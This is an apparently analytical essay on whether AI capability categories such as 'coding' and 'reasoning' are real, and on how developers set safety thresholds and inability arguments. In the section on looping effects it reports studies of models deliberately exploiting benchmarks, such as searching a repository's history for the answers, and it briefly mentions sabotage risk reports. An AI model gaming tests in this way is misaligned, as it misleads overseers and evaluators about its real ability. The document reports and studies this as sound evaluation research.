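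Other results fit a single cause better. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on computer-generated tasks. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the same scores to 45.6% and 6.8%. In log-odds, the geometry gain was 2.8 times the algebra gain after algorithmic training and 2.2 times after games. These ratios agree reasonably well given the very low starting score in geometry, although the two patterns look quite different in percentage points. However, training on games lowered the score on a set of abstract puzzles by 2.2 points, and training on the same mixture of mathematical tasks raised scores on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points in one model and 1.1 in another.

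### Learning from a teacher

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and is trained, token by token, toward the choices a teacher model would have made. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that students trained this way on mathematics problems also became better at code. When the teacher and student came from the same base model, the student approached the teacher's level in code without training on any coding problems. When they came from different base models, training on code improved the student's coding much more than training on mathematics did.

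Training seems to have made the student more like its teacher in general, including in the teacher's weaknesses, so these results don't establish that mathematics and code draw on one capability. One of the teachers was worse at science than its student, and training with that teacher lowered the student's science score whether the problems came from mathematics or science. If the student was becoming more like its teacher, the change in each score depends on the gap between them on that test, which need not be related to the test's loading. Li and colleagues also found that problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved, so the student wasn't just learning the answers.

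Training a student model with several expert teachers, each for a different domain, produced a "seesaw", in which giving more weight to one expert also changed the student's abilities in other domains. A firm that trains a model only on coding problems, hoping to improve only its coding, can't assume its other abilities will stay the same.

### Comparison with the prediction

None of these studies tested the proportional prediction directly. To do so, researchers would estimate loadings from a large set of unrelated models, train one model in several different ways, and check whether its gains on tests it wasn't trained on were proportional to those loadings. All the tests would need to accept answers in any readable form, so that learning the format couldn't be mistaken for a gain in capability.

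Existing results count against the simplest view, that training raises only a single general reasoning capability. They are compatible with a general capability alongside narrower ones, and with many small skills that different subjects share. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning into calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for errors. Supervised training on mathematics often improved one or two of these skills and made others worse than before training, while reinforcement learning produced a more even profile. Subject may also be the wrong way to divide capabilities. According to *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), practice on one mathematical topic helps with another mainly when the two require similar methods.

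### Creating a capability or bringing it out

Even when training clearly raises a score, it may not have given the model a new capability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by letting them try each problem many times. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success is

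1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 1% to 50%, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises only from 92% to nearly 100%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely but eliminates some of the rarer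 ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

A model can also reach the right number by luck if it has enough attempts. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest arithmetic problems it had solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that the trained model's solutions had a high probability under the base model, though they tested this on only two problems.

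Venhoff and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. The base model did much better once it had help choosing what kind of step to take next. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), they report that adjusting the activations on 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the improvement that reinforcement learning produces. This method recovered far less of the improvement from imitating a stronger model, which fits Yue and colleagues' contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation.

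### Evidence that training can build something new

The best reply comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented language of symbols, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. Its task was to shorten a string to a single symbol by applying rules. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model's answer was limited to 256 tokens, and the harder problems needed more steps than would fit.

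The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Training rewarded only correctly formatted answers that ended in the right symbol, but the model learned valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", and reused them on new problems. When the researchers instead trained a copy to imitate its own successful answers, it also found shortcuts, but many were invalid. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logical circuits.

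This is good evidence that training can build a new procedure out of simpler steps. It is weaker evidence that the base model lacked the ability to solve the problems, because the token limit left too little room to work through them one rule at a time. With a larger limit, the base model might have solved some of them.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained small models on artificial problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning then did not improve pass@128 on problems of that length, but it did on longer problems if the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could still occasionally solve. Reinforcement learning also transferred to a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if 1% of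 the original training data came from that setting, but not if only 0.1% did. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and code, which are already plentiful in base models' training data, so on this account they looked where new capabilities were least likely to appear.

Practice problems can be too hard because the training algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts would include a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by adding a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability before each of three rounds of training.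 Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while this method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. Since the teacher supplied some of the solutions, this result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning alone.

Some other evidence for new capabilities is less convincing than it looks. *KARL* (2026), about models that search for information over many steps, reports that the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. But training could produce this result merely by raising the chance of success on each attempt. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and one that succeeds 40% of the time has a 64% chance in two.

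### What "already having" a capability means

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a base model already having a capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's boundary if the model would solve it at least once given unlimited attempts. This definition is too generous, because a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof that fits within its length limit. Training could then hardly ever create a capability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts, 128 or 1,024. But nothing about the model determines where to set such a limit. A limit of 256 attempts, for example, puts the line at a success rate of roughly 0.3%.

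Harding and Sharadin's definition implies the opposite, because it requires that a capable model would reliably succeed if it tried. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts therefore lacks the capability, and training that raises its success rate to 90% creates it. An instrumentalist can choose between these standards according to purpose. One success in a thousand may be enough for someone who can check answers automatically, but not for someone who needs the first answer to be right.

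Another approach is to measure how much training the improvement takes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to distinguish eliciting a latent capability from teaching a new one by measuring how much predictive structure the model takes from the training data. It starts from the idea that minimal data may be enough to elicit a capability the model already has. By this standard, LIMO's 817 examples suggest elicitation, since they seem far too few to teach a model to reason from scratch. However, the standard is a matter of degree, and a short lesson can sometimes teach something new, as when someone learns the rules of a game from a single page.

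A realist will want to know whether the mechanism existed before training. Abdulsalam and colleagues' base model had the individual rules but almost never combined them into shortcuts, so it had the parts of the later capability but not the procedure. For ordinary language models the evidence is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a base model had got wrong and its trained version got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so it could already find the answers. The study also identified a small set of internal features whose removal substantially lowered mathematical accuracy. Adding those features to the base model recovered only a small part of the improvement, so they do not fully explain why the trained model finds the answers more reliably.

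## Are capability categories natural kinds?

Anyone who says that training created a model's "reasoning", or merely brought it out, assumes that the many things people call reasoning are one kind of thing. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if its members share properties for an underlying reason, so that findings about some members apply to others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* gives water, dogs and hurricanes as examples and contrasts them with arbitrary sets. A vet who learns that chocolate poisons some dogs can expect it to poison the rest, but someone who finds three steel objects in a drawer has much less reason to expect the fourth to be steel.

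### Clusters of properties

*Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) gives the account of natural kinds that best suits capabilities. Boyd argues that many natural kinds have no strict definition, but are clusters of properties that often occur together because of some mechanism. His main example is biological species, whose members tend to have similar anatomy and behaviour partly because they interbreed. Some animals lack some of the properties typical of their species, and some populations fall between two species, but Boyd thinks a definition that removed this vagueness would misrepresent how species evolve.

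Boyd thinks people should fit a definition to the causes at work only if they want to use the category for prediction or explanation. Biologists can't define "gene" however they like, whereas the definition of "fish fork" is largely a matter of convention. Other categories depend on both causes and convention. Legal marriage in New York, for example, depends on consent, which is psychological, and on rules about who counts as clergy.

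The category "coding" might include writing a function from a description, finding a bug, predicting a program's output and explaining old code. Coding is a natural kind among AI models if models that are good at some of these tasks are usually good at the others, and if some mechanism explains why. Findings about some models should then apply to other models that can code. For example, if several models get worse at finding bugs as files get longer, the others should tend to have the same weakness.

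The mechanism that holds a cluster of skills together might be inside each model, like the 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for both sums and months, or it might be outside. Interbreeding between animals helps keep a species' traits together, and developers could similarly keep coding skills together by training all their models on the same public code and similar practice problems. To test this, researchers could train a model in an unusual way, such as only on finding bugs. If a shared internal mechanism holds the coding skills together, the model should also get better at writing functions. If only the usual training holds them together, the model may not improve at writing functions.

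Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, thinks that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a natural kind, and that the stability of the cluster of properties is what matters. An instrumentalist can readily accept such kinds, because stability is what prediction requires. But someone who knows only that a cluster has been stable can't tell which changes in training would break it up.

The evidence from inside models doesn't fit the usual capability categories well. Han and colleagues' ablations grouped code with arithmetic and logic, and separated all three from reasoning about physical objects and people. This suggests a natural kind broader than coding but narrower than reasoning. However, Merullo and colleagues separated arithmetic from logic by editing a model's weights.

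### Kinds among models and kinds within a model

Most of the evidence that AI capabilities cluster comes from comparisons between models. In *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, Godman and Bellander argue that comparisons between people don't establish kinds within a person. People who socialise more may also pay more compliments, because caring people do both. Yet each of them might pay fewer compliments in a week when they socialise more, because socialising is tiring. Researchers can correct a mistaken inference about compliments by measuring the same people repeatedly. The problem is more serious for a latent variable such as extraversion, because psychologists identified the variable from differences between people.

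Godman and Bellander describe a study in which Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 young adults nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months. Each person's pattern of good and bad days differed from the pattern of differences between people, and varied from person to person. These individual patterns generally did not support a hierarchy with a general factor at the top. Someone who did unusually well on a speed task one day was not predictably better at a memory task that day.

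Godman and Bellander see a dilemma for psychology. Psychologists can keep their factors because the factors predict well. In one study, general intelligence at age 11 explained between 20% and 60% of the variance in school results at 16, depending on the academic subject. But psychologists must then stop explaining this predictive success by a property that each person has. Or they can study individuals over time and risk finding few kinds that apply to everyone.

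The argument also applies to leaderboards. The mismatch in people arises partly because genes differ between people but don't change within a person. Similarly, a factor found across a leaderboard may reflect architecture and original training text, which differ between models but are fixed in a finished model.

What counts as variation within a model also depends on how researchers look for it. Godman and Bellander note that measurements spread over a year would pick up seasonal effects, while measurements over a week would pick up effects of the time of day. Similarly, varying the prompts given to a finished model might reveal a factor for answer format, whereas comparing checkpoints might reveal one for the amount of training.

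Godman and Bellander consider whether something in people's surroundings could explain the factors instead, but find no clear candidate. For AI models, the data and methods that developers share are an obvious candidate. "Coding" could therefore be a natural kind across the AI industry's models without being one within any single model. The category would then be reliable enough for a buyer choosing between models, but not for an engineer altering one.

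### Categories borrowed from people

Many capability categories come from research on human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which summarises a century of factor analyses of human test scores, and scores each out of 10. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

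The equal weights are a convention, but whether the abilities cluster in models as they do in people is a question of fact, and results on memory suggest that they may not. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relates the ten abilities to an older list of human ones, in which storing and retrieving long-term memories count as a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues score the two separately, and GPT-5 got 4 points for retrieval and none for storage. People keep adding to the memories they retrieve, whereas a language model gets most of its knowledge from training, after which its weights stay fixed, so it can recall a great deal without being able to store anything new.

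Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that it is an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. They compare it to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

They want researchers to check for measurement invariance first. A test is invariant between two groups if members with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In a factor model, this means both groups must have the same loadings and the same average answers at a given level of the trait. If these differ, either the test is flawed or the trait is different in the two groups.

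A model can have average scores similar to people's on a personality questionnaire without answering it as people do. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item. It scores 4 for "I am talkative" but 2 for "I am quiet", because testers reverse the scale for items that point the other way. If half the extraversion items are reversed, its average for extraversion is 3. Human averages for the five traits in one sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's average looks human even though its answers did not depend on the items.

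Sühr and colleagues extend the objection to comparisons between models. MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law could raise its overall score considerably, but it would be absurd to say this made the model more generally intelligent. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but propose that researchers look for new constructs that describe how models actually differ.

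The objection is weaker when the test is a sample of the work itself. If a model fixes a bug, the bug is fixed, even if a person would have fixed it differently. But the model's success may not imply the other things it would imply about a person. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam. A lawyer who has passed it seldom makes up cases, but a client can't assume the same of a language model. A judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system, not necessarily GPT-4, had invented.

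Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar difference with a human test of working memory, in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The models could always see their earlier moves, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. A low score therefore reflects trouble using earlier moves in the models but mainly trouble remembering them in people, although the sample of people was small.

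These results don't rule out Freiesleben's proposal to start from a theory of human abilities and revise it, but researchers should then treat the human categories as hypotheses about models. They also need to decide what population of models to test these hypotheses on, which Sühr and colleagues regard as an open problem.

### How benchmark designers define their terms

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. About 61% treated what they measured as a composite of several abilities, and 37% treated it as a single ability. Just over half offered evidence that the benchmark measured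 what it was supposed to. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Designers also inherit categories from one another. About 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and 38% used human exams or other existing material. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is a poor guide to how a model handles large numbers.

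Better definitions would make scores easier to interpret, but they wouldn't turn a category into a natural kind. Fish forks aren't a natural kind, even though people can agree on what they are. Scientists also don't need an agreed definition to study a kind, since biologists studied species long before they agreed on how to define them.

### Looping effects

Categories can also change the things they describe. When scientists classify people, the people may change in response, and the scientists then have to revise what they believed about them. Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the looping effect and describes such people as "moving targets".

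His best-known example is multiple personality, which Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, breaks down into stages. Psychiatrists introduce the concept and treat certain patients accordingly. Some patients come to identify with the diagnosis and develop new symptoms, and psychiatrists revise their account of the condition to include them. For example, the number of personalities per patient rose over the years. A label can also have the opposite effect, since someone who learns that others regard them as a child abuser may change their behaviour so that the label no longer applies.

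Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, argues that AI chat tools only seem to take part in such loops, since they can't react to a label or change. This is true of a finished model, whose weights stay the same whatever people call it, but developers can react to the label and change the next model. Khalidi points out that even in human cases, people other than those classified can drive a loop, for instance by campaigning to have child prostitution recognised as child abuse. He concludes that the things classified don't need to be aware of the classification. In dog breeding, for example, a kennel club writes a standard for a breed, breeders choose puppies that fit it, and the club may later revise it, all without the dogs being aware of the standard.

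There are at least three ways in which a loop could arise in AI.

Developers decide that models should be better at "reasoning" or "logic", collect problems under that heading and train on them. Yang and colleagues found that training on problems labelled as logic raised a model's logic score far more than training on other subjects did. If some developers trained heavily on logic and others did not, factor analysts might find a "logic" factor that existed largely because developers had sorted their data that way.

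"Reasoning models" may be an example of the whole loop. Developers trained models to work through problems at length, and researchers began to treat those models as a separate class. The study of cost-efficient testing, for example, left them out of its main analysis. The models don't need to understand the word "reasoning" for the loop to work, because the developers who train them understand it. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that their neuropsychological tests could also become a source of training material. Models trained on the tests might become more like people in the tested abilities, or only better at the tests.

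When developers use a benchmark to choose or train models, scores can rise without the skill improving. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 recorded attempts that had passed tasks on five benchmarks, looking for passes that a model had obtained by deliberately exploiting the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, a common method was to search the project's saved history for the correct solution. The table shows the share of passed tasks on which they confirmed at least one such exploit.

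| Model | Tasks | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Language models judged the attempts. Two researchers checked 39 by hand and agreed with each other on 31, and the models' classifications matched theirs on all 31. Different tasks don't fully explain the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But the models ran under different conditions, and the comparison doesn't establish that training towards benchmarks caused the rise, or what caused the fall.

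The same benchmark can measure different things in successive models. Fable 5's 15.4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, may partly reflect how often each model found the answers. Testers can respond by revising the benchmark, which completes the loop. In one repair, Luo and colleagues blocked the route a model had used and found that the same information was still available by another route. None of the attempts they evaluated against the final repairs reached the information.

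A model can exploit a coding test without understanding the label "coding", because it only needs to find something that passes. Luo and colleagues' definition of a violation generally requires evidence that the model knowingly chose to exploit the test, but this requires knowledge of the test, not of the category.

**Learning from text about AI.** Developers train language models on text that includes descriptions of language models. A model might learn from such text that systems like it are bad at counting letters, and then miscount them more often. This is the closest of the three to Hacking's human cases, because the model would have to apply a description of language models to itself.

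Claude mistakenly claimed that it adds by carrying the one. Text had apparently shaped how Claude described its ability without teaching it that method. A change in how a model describes itself is therefore not evidence that the ability has changed.

To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents stating that language models can't count letters, and another on documents saying the same of an invented machine. If only the first copy got worse at counting letters, that would suggest the model had applied the description to itself. If both got worse, the documents had probably affected counting in some simpler way. The documents should contain no examples of wrong counts, since a model could copy those without applying the description to itself.

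### Can an engineered category be real?

Hacking thought that looping made it wrong to treat categories of people as natural kinds, and he later gave up the idea of natural kinds altogether. Boyd accepts that classification can profoundly change the things people classify, but denies that this makes the resulting kind any less real. Classifying something changes it only through ordinary causes. For example, when a developer labels a set of problems "coding" and trains a model on them, the training changes the model's weights and therefore what it can do. By contrast, Artificial Analysis can change a model's coding index by reweighting the benchmarks, without changing the model.

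Dachshunds show why Boyd's reply is plausible. Breeders created them to fit a description, but their long backs are still real. Vets can predict that dachshunds will have more spinal trouble than most dogs, even though spinal trouble was never part of the description. Curry similarly thinks that IQ tests track a real pattern even though the tests helped shape the abilities of the people who took them. Hauswald (2016), in *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds*, treats looping kinds as clusters of causally connected properties that change over time.

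Many realists define a real kind as one that doesn't depend on anybody's concepts, and Khalidi concludes that engineered kinds fail that requirement. Realists about AI can avoid the problem by distinguishing how a model acquired a capability from whether it has it now. A model might be good at coding only because somebody invented coding benchmarks, and still have that ability when nobody is testing it. This is compatible with the realist claim that capabilities exist independently of tests, as long as the claim is about the finished model.

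Boyd's reply shows that engineered categories can be natural kinds, but it doesn't show that "coding" or "reasoning" is one. Training towards a category may strengthen a cluster, whereas exploiting a benchmark raises the score without a matching improvement in the skill. Even a real cluster may last only as long as developers keep training models in much the same way, so evidence from one generation of models may not apply to the next.

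Researchers could test how far "coding" depends on current practice by training models on the same material divided differently, for example by the kind of operation a problem requires instead of by subject. If the skills now called coding still rose and fell together, the category would have support beyond the labels on the training data. If skills instead clustered along the new divisions, the category would probably be a product of how developers organised their work.

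## Safety thresholds and claims that a model cannot do something

Developers also use capability terms to decide whether a model is safe to release. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A developer that places a model below a threshold is making an inability claim, a claim that the model cannot do some specified thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A mistaken claim of this kind could do far more harm than a misleading coding leaderboard.

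### How developers define thresholds

A threshold could refer to a property inside the model, to performance on stated tests, or to effects in the world. The table classifies three developers' thresholds. Four come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, which Anthropic still listed as current in December. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels.

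| Threshold | Definition in outline | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Effect |
| Anthropic: novel weapons of these kinds | A well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist | Effect |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model, and it has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | Partly the setting, partly a property of the model |
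| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Effect |
| OpenAI: High | The model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Effect |
| OpenAI: Critical | The model could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Effect |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability level | The model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards | Effect |

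Most of these thresholds concern effects, which depend on more than the model. For automated research, Anthropic counts a model's cost as competitive if it is within a factor of five of the researchers' cost. If computing became cheaper, a model could cross the threshold without any change to its weights. The misalignment threshold comes closest to describing an inner property, but the same model could be above it when running an AI company's training and below it when playing a video game.

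None of the definitions specifies both a test and a pass mark. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An earlier version of its policy came closer, with a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the OpenAI document, notes that the framework does not detail its capability tests. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a "holistic" assessment that builds on early-warning tests, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Leaving out the tests keeps a definition from going out of date when models master them, but two developers could then reach different verdicts from the same scores.

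Realists and instrumentalists can both accept these definitions. A realist takes the claim that a model "could" help a novice make a weapon to mean that the model has something that would produce this effect, while an instrumentalist takes it as a forecast of what would happen if a novice tried to make one with the model's help.

### A threshold met in advance

A company can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research before any of its models does. One way is to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency would each normally triple in a year, the combined gain would normally be 9-fold (3 × 3), and at the doubled rate it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

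On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in a document about its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the company expects its research to go and the earlier document is about a single model.

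The November statement mainly concerns models that did not exist yet, so it can't describe a property inside a model. An instrumentalist can read it literally, as a forecast. A realist can read it as a prediction that future models will have certain capabilities, but it is no evidence that current ones have them. The statement also claims that automation is speeding up research, but this causal claim is about how the company uses its models and doesn't require a single "research ability" inside them.

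Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare safeguards, but makes it less clear which model they are for. Anthropic requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold, but a determination about the company's overall progress doesn't identify any particular model as having crossed it.

### How an inability argument works

Developers can present a claim that a model cannot do something as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are meant to maintain them until a system goes out of service.

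Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the steps for cyberattacks. They built on a paper from the same year by Clymer and colleagues, which distinguished several kinds of safety argument. An inability argument holds that a model can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A control argument relies on the safeguards, and a trustworthiness argument on the model behaving well although it could do harm. The template for an inability argument has five main steps:

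1. The developer lists threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical training but no expertise in security uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to cover at least the easiest threats.
2. It chooses proxy tasks that are safe to test and predict success in a real attack. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
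3. It sets a threshold score by estimating how well people at different levels of skill do without the model. The non-expert should not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice with the model's help.
4. It tests the model working alone, under human supervision or as an assistant to people, depending on the threat.
5. It shows that the elicitation was adequate. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. For the most skilled attackers, testers should keep improving all three until further work brings little gain.

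Goemans and colleagues also describe ways the argument can fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on. A state might have a private collection of software flaws that makes better training data than anything the testers have. A model may score below its true ability. Some claims the argument needs, such as that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, remain assumptions without evidence.

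The first step assumes that a model that can't carry out the easiest attacks probably can't carry out harder ones. This is reasonable if hacking is one capability and attacks differ only in difficulty. But if hacking draws on many small skills, a model might lack a skill needed for an easy attack and have all those needed for a harder one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the company's Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, Elite, so difficulty clearly mattered at that level. Below it, the human difficulty ratings were a poor guide to how often the models succeeded.

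Developers have since found it harder to argue that a model lacks a capability. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI responded to this uncertainty without waiting for proof that Astra had those capabilities.

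### What sixty failures show

Suppose a model fails all of 60 independent runs of a hacking test. If its chance of success on each run is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A model with a success rate above 4.9% would succeed at least once in 60 runs more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper bound, 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

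This gives little assurance if an attacker can keep trying. A model with a 4.9% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in its next 60 attempts.

The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. Suppose the 60 runs are ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the model either always solves a task or never does. The tester then has only six independent results, and the model might be able to solve up to 39% of such tasks. If all 60 runs were attacks on one network, the tester would have only one independent result, and the model might be able to break into up to 95% of similar networks, a bound too high to be useful.

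The bound applies only to the kind of task tested and the elicitation used. The same model with a better prompt or an extra tool may have a different success rate, which the tester hasn't measured.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

A developer who says that the model *cannot* carry out an attack has to make several further claims, which realists and instrumentalists would support in different ways.

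| Claim to add | Realist's support | Instrumentalist's support |
|---|---|---|
| The model would also fail at the dangerous task | Both tasks need the same capability, and the model has too little of it | Low scores on the tested tasks have gone with failure at such tasks in the past |
| Better elicitation would not help enough | The network lacks something that the task requires | Further prompting, tools and fine-tuning have stopped raising the scores |
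| Success is too rare to help a persistent attacker | The model's capability is far below the task's difficulty | More runs, or a curve that has predicted rare successes before |
| People or other software could not fill the gap | The missing part is one that they could not supply | Tests of the model together with such help |
| The claim will stay true | The weights are fixed, and no likely outside change would supply the missing part | Regular new tests, with a date on which the old result expires |

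Under the realist's approach, an evaluator who knew that a hundred attacks all depended on one capability could rule them all out by showing that the model lacked it, without testing each attack. But nobody has identified such a capability for hacking. Models with equal scores can also use different mechanisms, so showing that a model lacks one mechanism doesn't rule out success by another.

The instrumentalist needs a record of successful predictions. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing how accurately people can forecast a model's results in untested conditions. Suppose ten earlier models scored below the threshold on the proxy tasks, and all ten then failed at realistic attacks. Up to 26% of such models might still succeed, by the same calculation as before. This figure assumes the next model is like the earlier ones, which may be false if its developer has changed how it trains models.

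The second claim is especially hard to support because fine-tuning on 817 mathematics problems was enough to improve LIMO's scores in other subjects. Whether fine-tuning creates a capability or brings out an existing one matters little for safety. If an attacker can cheaply fine-tune the model, its failures before fine-tuning are weak evidence that it is safe.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in.

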